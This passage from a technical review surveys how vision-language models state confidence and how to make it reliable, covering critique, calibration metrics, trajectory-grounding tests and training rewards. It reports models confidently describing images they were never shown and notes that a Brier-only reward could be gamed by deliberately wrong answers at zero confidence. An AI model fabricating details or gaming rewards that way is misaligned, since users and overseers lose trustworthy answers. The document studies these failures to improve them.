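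The method also worked when a model checked its own claims. The researchers trained OmniLMM 12B further on its verdicts about its own answers, and the share of its image descriptions that mentioned objects not in the picture fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. The model must therefore have identified many of its own mistakes, although the training improved its descriptions rather than its stated confidence.

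Going back to the image with specific questions also helped in *VISCO*. Wu and colleagues had models turn each reasoning step into questions, answer these from the image, and then write the critique. GPT-4o's critique score rose from 52.2 to 57.7, and its correction gain rose from 28.8 to 34.9. InternVL2 26B improved from 15.0 to 37.2 on perception tasks. It also judged 31.4% of the answers to be wrong, up from 11.1%.

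A model is more likely to find an error when it gets new evidence than when it checks the same input again. If a program crops and enlarges part of the picture, the vision encoder gets more pixels for a small object and produces different visual tokens. This should help with a distant sign or a crowded group of animals if the model chooses the right part to enlarge. Enlarging can't restore details that the camera didn't capture, and it won't help if the object is already clear but the model can't identify it.

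Tools and additional video frames can also supply new evidence. In one example from *MMCTAgent*, the question was which exercise followed the leg presses in a fitness video. The system found the leg presses but not the next exercise. The critic's feedback prompted it to search the following 30 seconds, where it found leg extensions. Searching new frames is much more useful than rereading the old reasoning. Tools can make mistakes too, but an object detector that counts five octopuses still gives the model evidence against its answer of one.

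A second model is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first, and choosing one from a different company may not ensure this. Koyama and colleagues found that models built on Qwen language models tended to favour each other's captions, as did some pairs from different companies, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. Combining five judges, with weights fitted to human ratings, gave a self-preference of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. The group's agreement with people was slightly better than GPT-4o's on one set of captions (56.4 against 56.1, where 100 is perfect) and slightly worse on another (59.0 against 61.5). This method also requires running five models for every answer.

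## Whether the score depends on the image and the reasoning

A useful confidence score should fall when the evidence for an answer gets worse. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), Du, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding increasing noise to the part of a picture containing the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but the model's average confidence barely changed.

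One caption in the paper calls this confidence "self-reported", but the model didn't write it down. The researchers calculated it from token probabilities over the whole response. At each token, they took the $k$ most probable candidates and averaged the negative logarithms of their probabilities $p_{t,i}$, then averaged the results over all $T$ tokens:

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{t,i}\right)$$

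A high value means that the model strongly favoured one candidate at each step, because the other candidates then have tiny probabilities. With two candidates, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.69. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its examples and its training method treat higher values as more confident.)

This measures how strongly the model favored the words it produced, not how likely its answer is to be right. A long response may contain hundreds of tokens, but only a few, such as a number read off a chart, depend on the damaged part of the image. Averaging them with the rest could explain some of the stability.

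Stated confidence is a single figure, so averaging can't hide a change in it. Yet in Ferdous's test on food photographs, it stayed almost the same in severe darkness, although accuracy fell sharply. The average token probability also changed little, falling by 5.7 percentage points. The fall in accuracy may be exaggerated, though. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), a follow-up, reports 60% accuracy for the same model at the same level of darkness, compared with 22% in the first test. The follow-up took more care to accept replies that gave only the name of the dish, which may explain part of the difference.

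### Training a model to react to a damaged picture

Du and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model, on 1,936 questions, each with a clear and a noisy version of its picture. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates several responses and the training makes the best-rewarded ones more likely. Besides rewards for a right answer and the correct format, the model received a reward for its confidence:

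$$R = \alpha \tanh\bigl(\beta\,(C - C')\bigr) + (2y - 1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$$

$C$ and $C'$ are the model's confidence with the clear and the noisy picture, $C_{\text{norm}}$ is a rescaled version of $C$, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards the model for being more confident with the clear picture than with the noisy one. The second term adds the model's confidence to the reward when the answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong.

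After training, the model's confidence changed much more when the pictures were damaged. The table shows how confidence on MathVision changed from its level with the original pictures. For scale, the paper's example responses have confidence values between about 15 and 17.

| Damage to the picture | Change before training | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Part of the picture covered | −0.24 | −1.13 |
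| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

Confidence was still a poor guide to correctness. On the original pictures, ECE fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, and AUROC rose from 0.548 to 0.594. Accuracy on this benchmark rose from 23.0% to 26.4%, enough to explain the lower ECE if the model was overconfident throughout.

The reward may be part of the cause. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the second term is worth $(2p-1)\,C_{\text{norm}}$ on average. When $p$ is above one half, this average is highest at maximum confidence, so the reward encourages full confidence even in an answer that is only 60% likely to be right.

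The paper's headline 8.8% accuracy gain is for a larger system, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro criticises the model's answers and votes on them. On MathVision, this system answered 38.0% of questions correctly without the confidence training and 42.4% with it.

### Answers that ignore the picture

Confidence may stay the same because the answer didn't depend on the damaged part of the image. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the object that each question asked about and measured how much the next-token probabilities of six open-weight models changed. The probabilities hardly changed on 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

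The models' vision encoders did register the blur. On 83 of these insensitive questions, a simple classifier could use each encoder's output to tell blurred pictures from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the model's most likely token changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. Zhang concludes that the information gets lost between the vision encoder and the answer. The test doesn't establish this, because a picture can be detectably blurred and still show a recognizable object. A blurred dog may still look like a dog, in which case the answer should stay the same.

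Zhang also asked the models for their confidence. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture, the correlation between stated confidence and sensitivity to the blur was between −0.08 and +0.05 for all six models. Stated confidence therefore gave users almost no information about whether a model had used the relevant part of the picture.

The leading models of late 2025 will answer questions about images they haven't been given. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. With extra instructions like those often used in benchmarks, the rate was 90% to 100% for most models. The researchers didn't ask for confidence scores, so this is evidence only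 about the models' wording. Letting models answer "unknown" may not help much. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), most models rarely chose that option, even when the visual evidence was extremely weak or absent.

Models' confident answers are often right even when the models haven't seen the image. Across six common benchmarks, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images.

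### Changing the written reasoning

A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence about the reliability of its answers. Singal (2026) found in *When Thinking Hurts* that longer reasoning went with more errors in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. On POPE, the model wrote an average of 74 tokens of reasoning before wrongly reporting an object and 60 before correctly reporting one. Length alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69.

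In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether stated confidence depends on the reasoning. They mainly compared Qwen3-VL-4B with VL-Calibration-4B, a version of it trained further to make its confidence match its accuracy. VL-Calibration gives separate scores for visual perception and reasoning, which they combined with a harmonic mean. They divided each response into a description of the picture, the reasoning and the answer, and called the whole response a *trajectory*. The model then gave a confidence from 0 to 10.

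They first replaced one part of the response and kept the other two. For each pair of alternative versions, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the eleven possible scores. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The table shows how often it was 0.1 or less, which they counted as little or no change.

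| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | VL-Calibration-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | About 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The results for descriptions and reasoning are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model that wrote the alternatives was instructed to keep the same final answer and, for descriptions, to stay consistent with the picture. Two accurate descriptions of the same picture should get the same score, so a stable score isn't a fault in that case. Replacing the answer is a better test, because two different answers to a mathematical problem can't normally both be right. The effect of calibration training also varies. For descriptions, the 8-billion-parameter versions differed much less, at 64–73% before training and 70–79% after.

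Next, the researchers hid a random share of the written reasoning while the model produced its score. The hidden words kept their positions in the text, but the model couldn't use them. Confidence fell slightly as the hidden share rose from zero to 75%, then went back up when all the reasoning was hidden. The models didn't need their reasoning to state high confidence, but they may still have used it when it was available. Random gaps make a text incoherent, which could explain the dip. A model that can't see its reasoning also still has the image, the question and the answer.

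Finally, they looked for phrases such as "wait", "actually" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of Qwen3-VL's responses and 57.2% of VL-Calibration's. They cut the response off just before such a phrase and asked for a confidence score, then did the same at the end of the sentence containing it, with the final answer held fixed. If the phrase expressed real doubt, the second score should usually be lower. The two scores differed by no more than 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL and 49.0% for VL-Calibration. VL-Calibration's score often changed, but it didn't systematically fall. In one case, Qwen3-VL corrected itself repeatedly, reached a wrong answer and gave it a confidence score of 9 out of 10.

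However, a single phrase such as "Let me recheck" is not strong evidence of a mistake, because the check may confirm the answer, and the second cut often comes before the check is finished. A sentence that reports an error, such as "I misread the angle", would be a better reason to expect the score to drop.

### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

Yang and colleagues turned these tests into a measure with two forms, the *Trajectory-Grounding Score* (TGS). Both use the model's average confidence, weighted by the probability of each score and rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

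$$\mu(C) = \sum_{c=0}^{10}\frac{c}{10}\,P(C=c)$$

*TGS-self* is the average change in confidence when the model can see its own working $\tau$ compared with when all of it is hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu(C \mid \tau) - \mu(C \mid \tau_{\text{hidden}})\bigr]$$

*TGS-pair* compares a good response with a copy that contains one planted error. To test the reasoning, the description and the answer stay unchanged. If $\mu_{\text{sound}}$ is the model's average confidence with sound reasoning and $\mu_{\text{flawed}}$ its average confidence with the error in the reasoning, the score is

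$$\text{TGS-pair}_{\text{reasoning}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mu_{\text{sound}} - \mu_{\text{flawed}}\bigr]$$

The versions of the score for the description and the answer work the same way, and the reported figure is the average of all three. The planted errors include a false colour or count, an arithmetic slip and a changed final answer. A positive score means confidence is higher with the good version, and a score of zero means the error makes no difference on average.

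| Model | ECE | AUROC | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| VL-Calibration-4B | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| VL-Calibration-8B | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

These are averages over ten benchmarks. Calibration training greatly improved ECE and AUROC, but neither form of TGS. For the 4B model, TGS-self fell from 0.043 to −0.012. The fall is real, but the 95% interval for the final value, −0.037 to 0.013, includes zero, so it doesn't show that seeing its reasoning makes the model less confident. For the 8B model, the interval lies just below zero.

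A TGS-self near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that seeing the working has no effect on a model's confidence or that it moves confidence in the right direction. Suppose the working raises confidence by 0.2 when the answer is right and lowers it by 0.2 when the answer is wrong, as it should. If half the answers are wrong, TGS-self is zero, and on harder questions, where more are wrong, it is negative. VL-Calibration-4B had its lowest TGS-self (−0.081) on the competition problems in MathVision and its highest (0.067) on A-OKVQA's commonsense questions about photographs, as one would expect if part of the effect came from difficulty. The base model's TGS-self was instead highest on MathVision (0.074), perhaps because any working, good or bad, made it more confident.

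TGS-pair avoids this problem by comparing good and flawed versions of the same response. It was positive for every model in the table, so planted errors lowered confidence, but only by five to eight percentage points on average. Some of the errors were hard to spot. Another model, InternVL3.5-8B, was shown both versions and picked the flawed one in 72% to 76% of pairs, which means it detected only about half of the errors if it guessed on the rest. But a model that noticed half the errors and cut its confidence by 50 percentage points each time would still have a TGS-pair of 0.25, several times higher than any in the table.

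### Calibrated on average

ECE and AUROC can improve without any attention to the working because a model can learn how often it is right on each kind of question. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about bar charts and gets 90 right, then answers 100 geometry problems and gets 30 right. It gives every bar-chart answer a confidence of 0.9 and every geometry answer 0.3. Its ECE is 0, and its AUROC is

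$$\frac{90 \times 70 + \tfrac{1}{2}(90 \times 10 + 30 \times 70)}{120 \times 80} \approx 0.81$$

The score depends only on the type of question, even though both results look excellent. All 100 bar charts have the same score, so it can't help a user find the ten that the model misread. If someone planted an error in the model's reasoning, its confidence wouldn't change, so both forms of TGS would be zero. Lin and colleagues' early work with GPT-3 used success rates for each type of question as training labels.

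The problem is clearer in a test with only one type of question. In the follow-up study by Ferdous, Qwen2-VL-2B nearly always stated a confidence of about 0.9 and was right about 90% of the time. Its ECE was 0.011, but its AUROC was 0.56, so its confidence scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Yang and colleagues believe that this explains their results, though they didn't test it directly. A direct test would measure AUROC within groups of similar questions. The best evidence in the paper comes from two sets of questions outside the ten main benchmarks, MM-Vet and GQA, which cover broader visual tasks than mathematics. On the main benchmarks, calibration training raised average AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.77. On MM-Vet and GQA, it changed AUROC by 0.012 at most, and the 4B model's ECE got slightly worse on both. These results fit a model that has learned which mathematical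 problems it usually fails, because one that had learned to find flaws in its own working should have improved on MM-Vet and GQA too.

The models may instead have judged difficulty from the picture itself. The picture stayed visible and unchanged in all of these experiments, so they show only how much the score depends on the written description.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. The main comparisons test open-weight models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, all based on Qwen3-VL, mostly on mathematical problems. InternVL3.5-8B had similarly low scores (0.046 for TGS-self and 0.069 for TGS-pair), but its language component also comes from the Qwen3 family. Leading closed models could behave differently.

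*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that larger text models did use their reasoning when scoring their confidence. Models trained to write long reasoning had better calibrated stated confidence than ordinary versions in 33 of 36 comparisons. The researchers then edited the reasoning of one 32-billion-parameter model on trivia questions, removing passages in which it considered alternatives or went back on a conclusion, which left only the case for its answer. Accuracy stayed at about 73%, but the model's confidence scores became less reliable, with ECE rising from 0.042 to 0.161 and AUROC falling from 0.782 to 0.734.

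The wording alone accounts for part of this dependence. When Yoon and colleagues removed or rewrote phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" but kept the rest as close to the original as possible, ECE rose to 0.109. AUROC also rose, to 0.837, so the phrases lowered the model's overconfidence without helping it separate right answers from wrong ones. These effects were larger than those in the study by Yang and colleagues, possibly because the edits were larger. Yoon and colleagues removed whole lines of argument, while the errors Yang and colleagues planted in descriptions and reasoning typically changed less than 2% of the words.

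### The wording of the confidence question

A confidence score should not depend on which of two equivalent questions a user asks. Meyer and colleagues tested this on text questions with two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They kept each model's 99 answers fixed and asked three questions about each answer: how likely it was to be true, a paraphrase of that question on a scale from 0 to 100, and how likely it was to be *wrong*. They subtracted the last probability from one, so all three scores should have matched.

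| Model and new wording | Average change in score | Answers that crossed a cut-off of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, paraphrase | 0.084 | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek Flash, chance of being wrong | 0.043 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, paraphrase | 0.053 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, chance of being wrong | 0.066 | 6.1% |

If a system passed answers scoring at least 0.8 and sent the rest to a reviewer, changing only the wording would have changed how it handled between four and nine of the 99 answers. No wording was best for both models. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927. With fewer than ten wrong answers per model, these differences could be due to chance. Some of the changes in Claude's scores may also be variation between runs, because the researchers couldn't turn off randomness for that model.

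Asking for confidence at a different point mattered more for DeepSeek. Its ECE was 0.029 when it gave a score along with its answer, but 0.133 when it scored the same answer in a separate call. In the separate call, its average confidence was 0.776, well below its accuracy of 0.909. The scores from both methods still ranked its answers well, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.920. These models' scores helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the exact figure depended on the prompt. A cut-off chosen for one prompt may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and questions.

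### Stated confidence as testimony

Calibration may be the wrong standard for a score that can match accuracy without responding to the evidence. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues this and calls the calibration of stated confidence a category error. On this view, a token probability is like an instrument reading, which it makes sense to check against the facts, but "I'm 95% sure" is testimony, which people judge by the witness's reasons and response to new facts.

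The paper proposes three standards. Confidence should fall in response to a *defeater*, which is a fact that undermines the reasons for a belief. It should be lower when the model gives weaker reasons. What the model writes should be coherent with what it sees. Suppose a model reports one octopus because it can see a single head. The model should become less sure if the user points out another head behind a rock, but it has no new reason to if the user only repeats "are you certain?"

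To illustrate its argument, the paper reports a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification questions. The test conditions included image noise, covered areas, challenges in the text, and pressure without reasons. The model cited specific visual details for its answers, but its confidence stayed near the maximum when mild damage to the images made those details harder to see. Calibration measures showed that the model was overconfident, but not that its confidence failed to reflect how visible those details were. Thirty questions are too few to estimate how often this happens.

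The argument is right that calibration describes a whole set of scores and can't settle whether a particular one is justified. In the bar-chart example, a user who knows that the model is right on 90% of charts still has no reason to trust its reading of this chart more than its reading of any other. But calling calibration a category error goes too far. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain also makes a statement to an audience, and it is sensible to check whether it rains on about 70% of the days with that forecast.

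Anyone who sets a cut-off needs this check. Suppose that accepting a right answer saves an amount $b$ and accepting a wrong one costs $c$. If the chance of being right is $p$, accepting the answer is worthwhile when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the cut-off for accepting an answer should be 0.9. This only works if answers with a score of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. A model can have good reasons for its scores and adjust them sensibly without meeting this condition. For example, it could lower its confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 each time the picture got worse and still be right only half the time.

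Reasons are also hard to use as a standard when the reader can't check them. The models in the *Mirage* study gave detailed visual reasons for answers about pictures that didn't exist. A user who relies on the model to describe a picture can't check the model's reasons against it.

The testimony argument does identify a real danger for people who set cut-offs, because a score that doesn't respond to the evidence may stop being calibrated when conditions change. Ferdous used token probabilities, not stated confidence, to set cut-offs that accepted 90% of a model's answers on clear photographs, then applied those cut-offs to damaged ones. With a compressed 2-billion-parameter model and strong glare, 12% of all the answers were wrong but still passed. With a 7-billion-parameter model in severe darkness, the scores fell, so only 39% of the answers passed, and all of them were right.

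Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, combine the two standards in what they call *evidence-state calibration*. A model's confidence before it answers should match its chance of being right with the evidence it has, and should change whenever new evidence changes that chance. They trained text models to do this on medical diagnosis and questions that require several facts, which lowered the Brier score by up to 60% and raised AUROC by up to 0.16. For questions about images, the same standard would require testing each question with the picture clear, damaged and missing, and checking calibration separately for each.

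## Methods for making self-scores more reliable

How someone can improve a confidence score depends on their access to the model. Anyone can change the prompt or ask the question again. With token probabilities and a set of answers marked right or wrong, a program can calculate a better score than the one the model writes. People who run an open-weight model themselves can also hide part of the picture from it, or retrain it.

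### Asking about the picture first

Most models are worse calibrated on a problem presented as a graph than on the same problem presented as text, so Xuan and colleagues designed *Visual Confidence-Aware Prompting*, a two-round method that handles the image separately. In the first round, the model describes the image in detail and states its confidence in the description. In the second round, it answers the question and gives a final confidence score, taking the description and the first score into account.

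They compared this with three other prompts on the image version of IsoBench. The standard prompt was the one from their main tests. The Top-K prompt asked for three possible answers with a confidence score for each, and they kept the answer with the highest score. The self-reflection prompt asked for the confidence score in a second message, after the answer. The table shows the ECE over all the problems.

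| Model | Standard | Top-K | Self-reflection | Visual Confidence-Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.467 | 0.462 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.431 | 0.447 | 0.402 | 0.365 |
| InternVL3 78B | 0.412 | 0.369 | 0.397 | 0.331 |
| Skywork-R1V2 38B | 0.364 | 0.356 | 0.370 | 0.315 |
| o4-mini | 0.110 | 0.130 | 0.089 | 0.095 |

The new prompt did best on every model except o4-mini, where self-reflection did slightly better. Higher accuracy explains some of the gain. Qwen2.5-VL 72B got 57.0% of the problems right with the new prompt and 53.7% with the standard one, which could account for half of its improvement. But Skywork's accuracy stayed at 53.8%, so its confidence scores must have changed.

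This requires one extra reply and works with any chat model, but the errors are still large. The comparison also measured only accuracy and ECE, so it doesn't show whether the prompt helps a user find the wrong answers.

### Challenging the answer

*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for medical images that puts more pressure on the model and is based on police interrogation. The prompt first warns the model that it will be punished for a confident mistake. After the model gives an answer and a score, the next message says that the answer seems wrong, asks for an explanation, or does both. Finally, a second model, Llama 3 8B, writes a new score based on the question, the answer, the original score and the first model's defence, without access to the image.

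On 1,179 questions from three medical benchmarks, this cut ECE by about 40% on average across four small open-weight models. For LLaVA-Med, a medical model, ECE fell from 0.443 to 0.262. AUROC rose only from 0.495 to 0.551, and the best of the four models reached 0.593. The new scores were closer to the models' accuracy but still nearly useless for deciding which answers to check.

The warning about punishment contributed little, and when used alone it raised average expected calibration error (ECE) for three of the four models. Most of the improvement came from the challenge, but the study doesn't separate its effect from that of Llama, the text model that gives the final score. A text model that gave every answer a low score would also reduce overconfidence. In the paper's example, the model answers with full confidence that a chest scan shows a liver, then apologises when challenged. Llama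 still scores the answer 7 out of 10, which is high given the apology.

### Repeated and reworded questions

Agreement among repeated answers usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but it takes much longer to compute. *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on four image benchmarks. One agreement method, Semantic Entropy, groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. The other, VL-Uncertainty, also varies the input in ways that shouldn't change the answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the four benchmarks and the time per question on one of them.

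| Score | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B | Time per question, LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.6 s |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 7.1 s |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 13.6 s |

Semantic Entropy was no better than stated confidence for Qwen. Agreement tells a user little when a model keeps giving the same answer.

Yes/no questions make this worse, because sampling more answers to the same question often produces the same word. Liu, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Object Hallucinations with Verified Atomic Confidence Estimation*, therefore reword the question instead. A text model splits an answer into single claims, turns each claim into a yes/no question ("Is there a truck?") and writes $n$ versions of it. The multimodal model answers all of them from the image. If token probabilities are available, each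 answer $\hat{a}_i$ that matches the majority $\bar{a}$ counts in proportion to its probability:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{a}_i = \bar{a}\}\; p(\hat{a}_i \mid q_i, v)$$

Here $q_i$ is the reworded question and $v$ is the image. If four of five versions get a "yes", each with a probability of 0.6, plain agreement is 0.8 but $C$ is 0.48. $C$ is lower because the model was close to answering "no" each time it answered "yes".

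For both main models tested, answers to reworded versions of a question disagreed more when the majority answer was wrong. The difference was far too consistent to be chance, but the paper doesn't report how well disagreement identifies individual mistakes. It mainly measures the effect of having a text model rewrite the original response to fit the majority answers. This rewriting cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's image descriptions with an invented object from 49.5% to about 29%, while the share of real objects mentioned fell only from 51.1% to 49%.

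The questions have to be worded carefully because both models often misread negative ones, such as "Isn't there a ball in the image?", even when they answered the positive version correctly. Disagreement caused by such misreadings is not evidence about the image. The number of model calls also grows quickly. A description with ten claims and five versions of each question requires 50 calls to the multimodal model and 12 to the text model.

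### Combining token probabilities and stated confidence

Where token probabilities are available, a program can use them together with the stated score. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two signals on six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that they often diverge. For GPT-4o, token probabilities were much better than stated scores at separating correct answers from incorrect ones on MMBench, a general test of image understanding (an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.697). For InternVL3.5-8B on the harder MMMU-Pro, the stated scores were better (0.704 against 0.503).

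Some of the divergence may come from how the study handled missing scores. If a model didn't state its confidence in the required format, the program recorded 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.376 on MMBench, which the paper attributes to severe overconfidence. But the reported figures imply that the model was right about 88% of the time, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of the ECE. The rest must be underconfidence, which would be expected if many of the scores were the default 50%.

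To combine the signals, the program calculates five features $\phi_j$ for each answer. These are the token probability of the chosen option, its stated confidence, the similarity of the two, the option's lead over the runner-up, and how concentrated the probabilities are. The estimated chance of being right is

$$\hat{q} = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j\Bigr), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The program learns the weights $w_j$ from marked answers, then adjusts $b$ until the average estimate equals the model's accuracy. No weight can be negative, so a stronger signal never lowers the estimate. This is an odd rule for similarity, because two signals can also agree that an answer is doubtful.

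The method greatly improved calibration but not discrimination. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-8B's ECE was 0.514 with token probabilities, 0.419 with stated confidence and 0.024 with the two combined. But AUROC fell from 0.704 with stated confidence alone to 0.605 with the combination. Across the open-weight models and benchmarks, the combination ranked answers better than the stronger single signal about as often as it ranked them worse. Much of the gain in ECE could therefore come from remapping with labelled data, which requires only one signal.

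The method needs no extra samples from the model, but someone has to mark a set of answers first. In its present form, it works only for multiple-choice questions because it needs a probability for every option.

### Measuring how much the image helps

A model can have high token probabilities because the image supports its answer or because the answer is what people usually write. Park and colleagues try to separate these cases by hiding the relevant part of the image. Their method, VAUQ, uses *entropy*, which is low when the model strongly favours one token at each step and high when it is torn between several. If $H(y \mid v, t)$ is the average entropy over an answer $y$, given the image $v$ and the text $t$, the benefit of the image is

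$$\text{IS} = H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t) - H(y \mid v, t)$$

To produce $v_{\text{masked}}$, a program finds the patches of the image to which the model's middle layers paid most attention, and removes them. It then runs the same answer through the model again. The final score is

$$s = H(y \mid v, t) - \alpha \cdot \text{IS}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second part. A high $s$ is a warning that the answer may be wrong. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.3 with the full image, and $\alpha$ is 1. Hiding the key patches raises the first answer's entropy to 1.1 and the second's only to 0.4. Their scores are −0.5 and 0.2, so the second answer is more suspect, although the model was equally sure of both.

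The method's average AUROC on the same four benchmarks was 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.70 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.73 for InternVL3.5-8B. For all three models, this was higher than the average for either agreement method. It took only 0.73 seconds per question with LLaVA, because the model doesn't have to write any new answers.

The benefit of combining entropy with IS is clearest on pictures that contradict common knowledge. The ViLP benchmark pairs each question with an ordinary picture and an unusual one that has a different answer. With LLaVA, entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.832 on the ordinary pictures and 0.484 on the unusual ones. IS alone scored 0.609 and 0.752. The combination scored 0.836 and 0.704, so it roughly matched entropy on the ordinary pictures and kept most of IS's advantage on the unusual ones.

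VAUQ requires access to the model's attention and probabilities, so it can't be used with closed models. Park and colleagues describe it as training-free, but users still have to set $\alpha$ and the share of hidden patches. Choosing them on one benchmark, MM-Vet, and applying them to another, CVBench, lowered AUROC only from 0.732 to 0.723. The score also needs remapping before it can be read as a probability.

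### A reward for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for right answers. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR, subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence,

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

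A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward works out at

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true chance that the answer is right. The first term grows with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

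Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could give a deliberately absurd answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard measure for forecasts, brings the problem back. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence would earn 0.

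The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a text model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. ECE was 0.03, against 0.37 with ordinary reinforcement learning, and AUROC was 0.69 against 0.50. Accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21 against 0.46 and AUROC was 0.68 against 0.50. The improvement in ranking therefore carried over to new questions almost completely, but the improvement in calibration did so only partly.

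Most of the gain comes from the reward rather than from the uncertainty analysis that the model writes before its score. Adding the analysis to an ordinarily trained model lowered ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Removing it also cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, which may justify the higher ECE for users who pay by the token.

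### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the picture or from faulty reasoning about a correct reading. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train a model to give a separate confidence for each, $c_{\text{vis}}$ and $c_{\text{reas}}$, and combine them with a harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

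The lower score dominates, so a model that is sure of its logic but unsure of the picture reports doubt. (This isn't the probability that both steps are right. Two independent steps with chances of 0.8 have a joint chance of 0.64, but their harmonic mean is 0.8. Training adjusts the two scores until $\Phi$ fits, so neither should be read as a probability on its own.)

The reward has three parts with adjustable weights $\lambda$:

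$$R = \lambda_{\text{acc}}\,y - \lambda_{\text{cal}}\,(\Phi - y)^2 - \lambda_{\text{vis}}\,(c_{\text{vis}} - \tilde{S})^2$$

The first two are RLCR's reward with $\Phi$ as the confidence. The third needs a target for visual confidence. Because nobody has marked the model's descriptions as right or wrong, the method estimates this target by covering 80% of the image at random and measuring how much the probabilities of the words in the description change. A description gets a high target $\tilde{S}$ if the change is large and the entropy with the full image is low, which suggests that the model used the image and was sure of what it showed.

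This target is a rough guide to whether a description is correct. On 1,500 descriptions graded by Gemini 3 Pro, the underlying measure separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746. Training also rescales the measure within each batch, so an average description gets a target of about 0.5 even if nearly all the descriptions in the batch are correct.

Xiao and colleagues trained the model on 12,000 questions and tested it on 13 benchmarks, mostly of mathematical and logical reasoning. They report the effect of each step on Qwen3-VL-4B.

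| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
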